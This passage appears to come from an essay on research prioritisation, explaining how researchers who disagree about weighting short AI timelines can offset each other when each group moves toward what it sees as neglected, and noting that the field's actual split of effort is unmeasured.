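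Researchers who disagree about how much weight to give short timelines can also offset each other's efforts. Suppose 500 researchers think the field should put 80% of its effort into short timelines, and another 500 think 40% is right. If each group looks at the whole field and moves its members to whatever it considers neglected, the first group ends up working entirely on short timelines and the second entirely on long ones, for a 50/50 split. Anyone who looked at only one group would conclude that its members cared about only one scenario, although they all want the field to work on both.

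A person can follow the individual rule only if they know how the field currently divides its effort. Hiring and staff moves suggest that more of it goes to current models, but the available counts don't sort people by the timeline their work is for. That is also why Ord is unsure whether people are betting on an early arrival, and Delaney would like someone to measure the split. Without that measurement, two researchers can agree on every weight and still disagree about which scenario the next person should work on.
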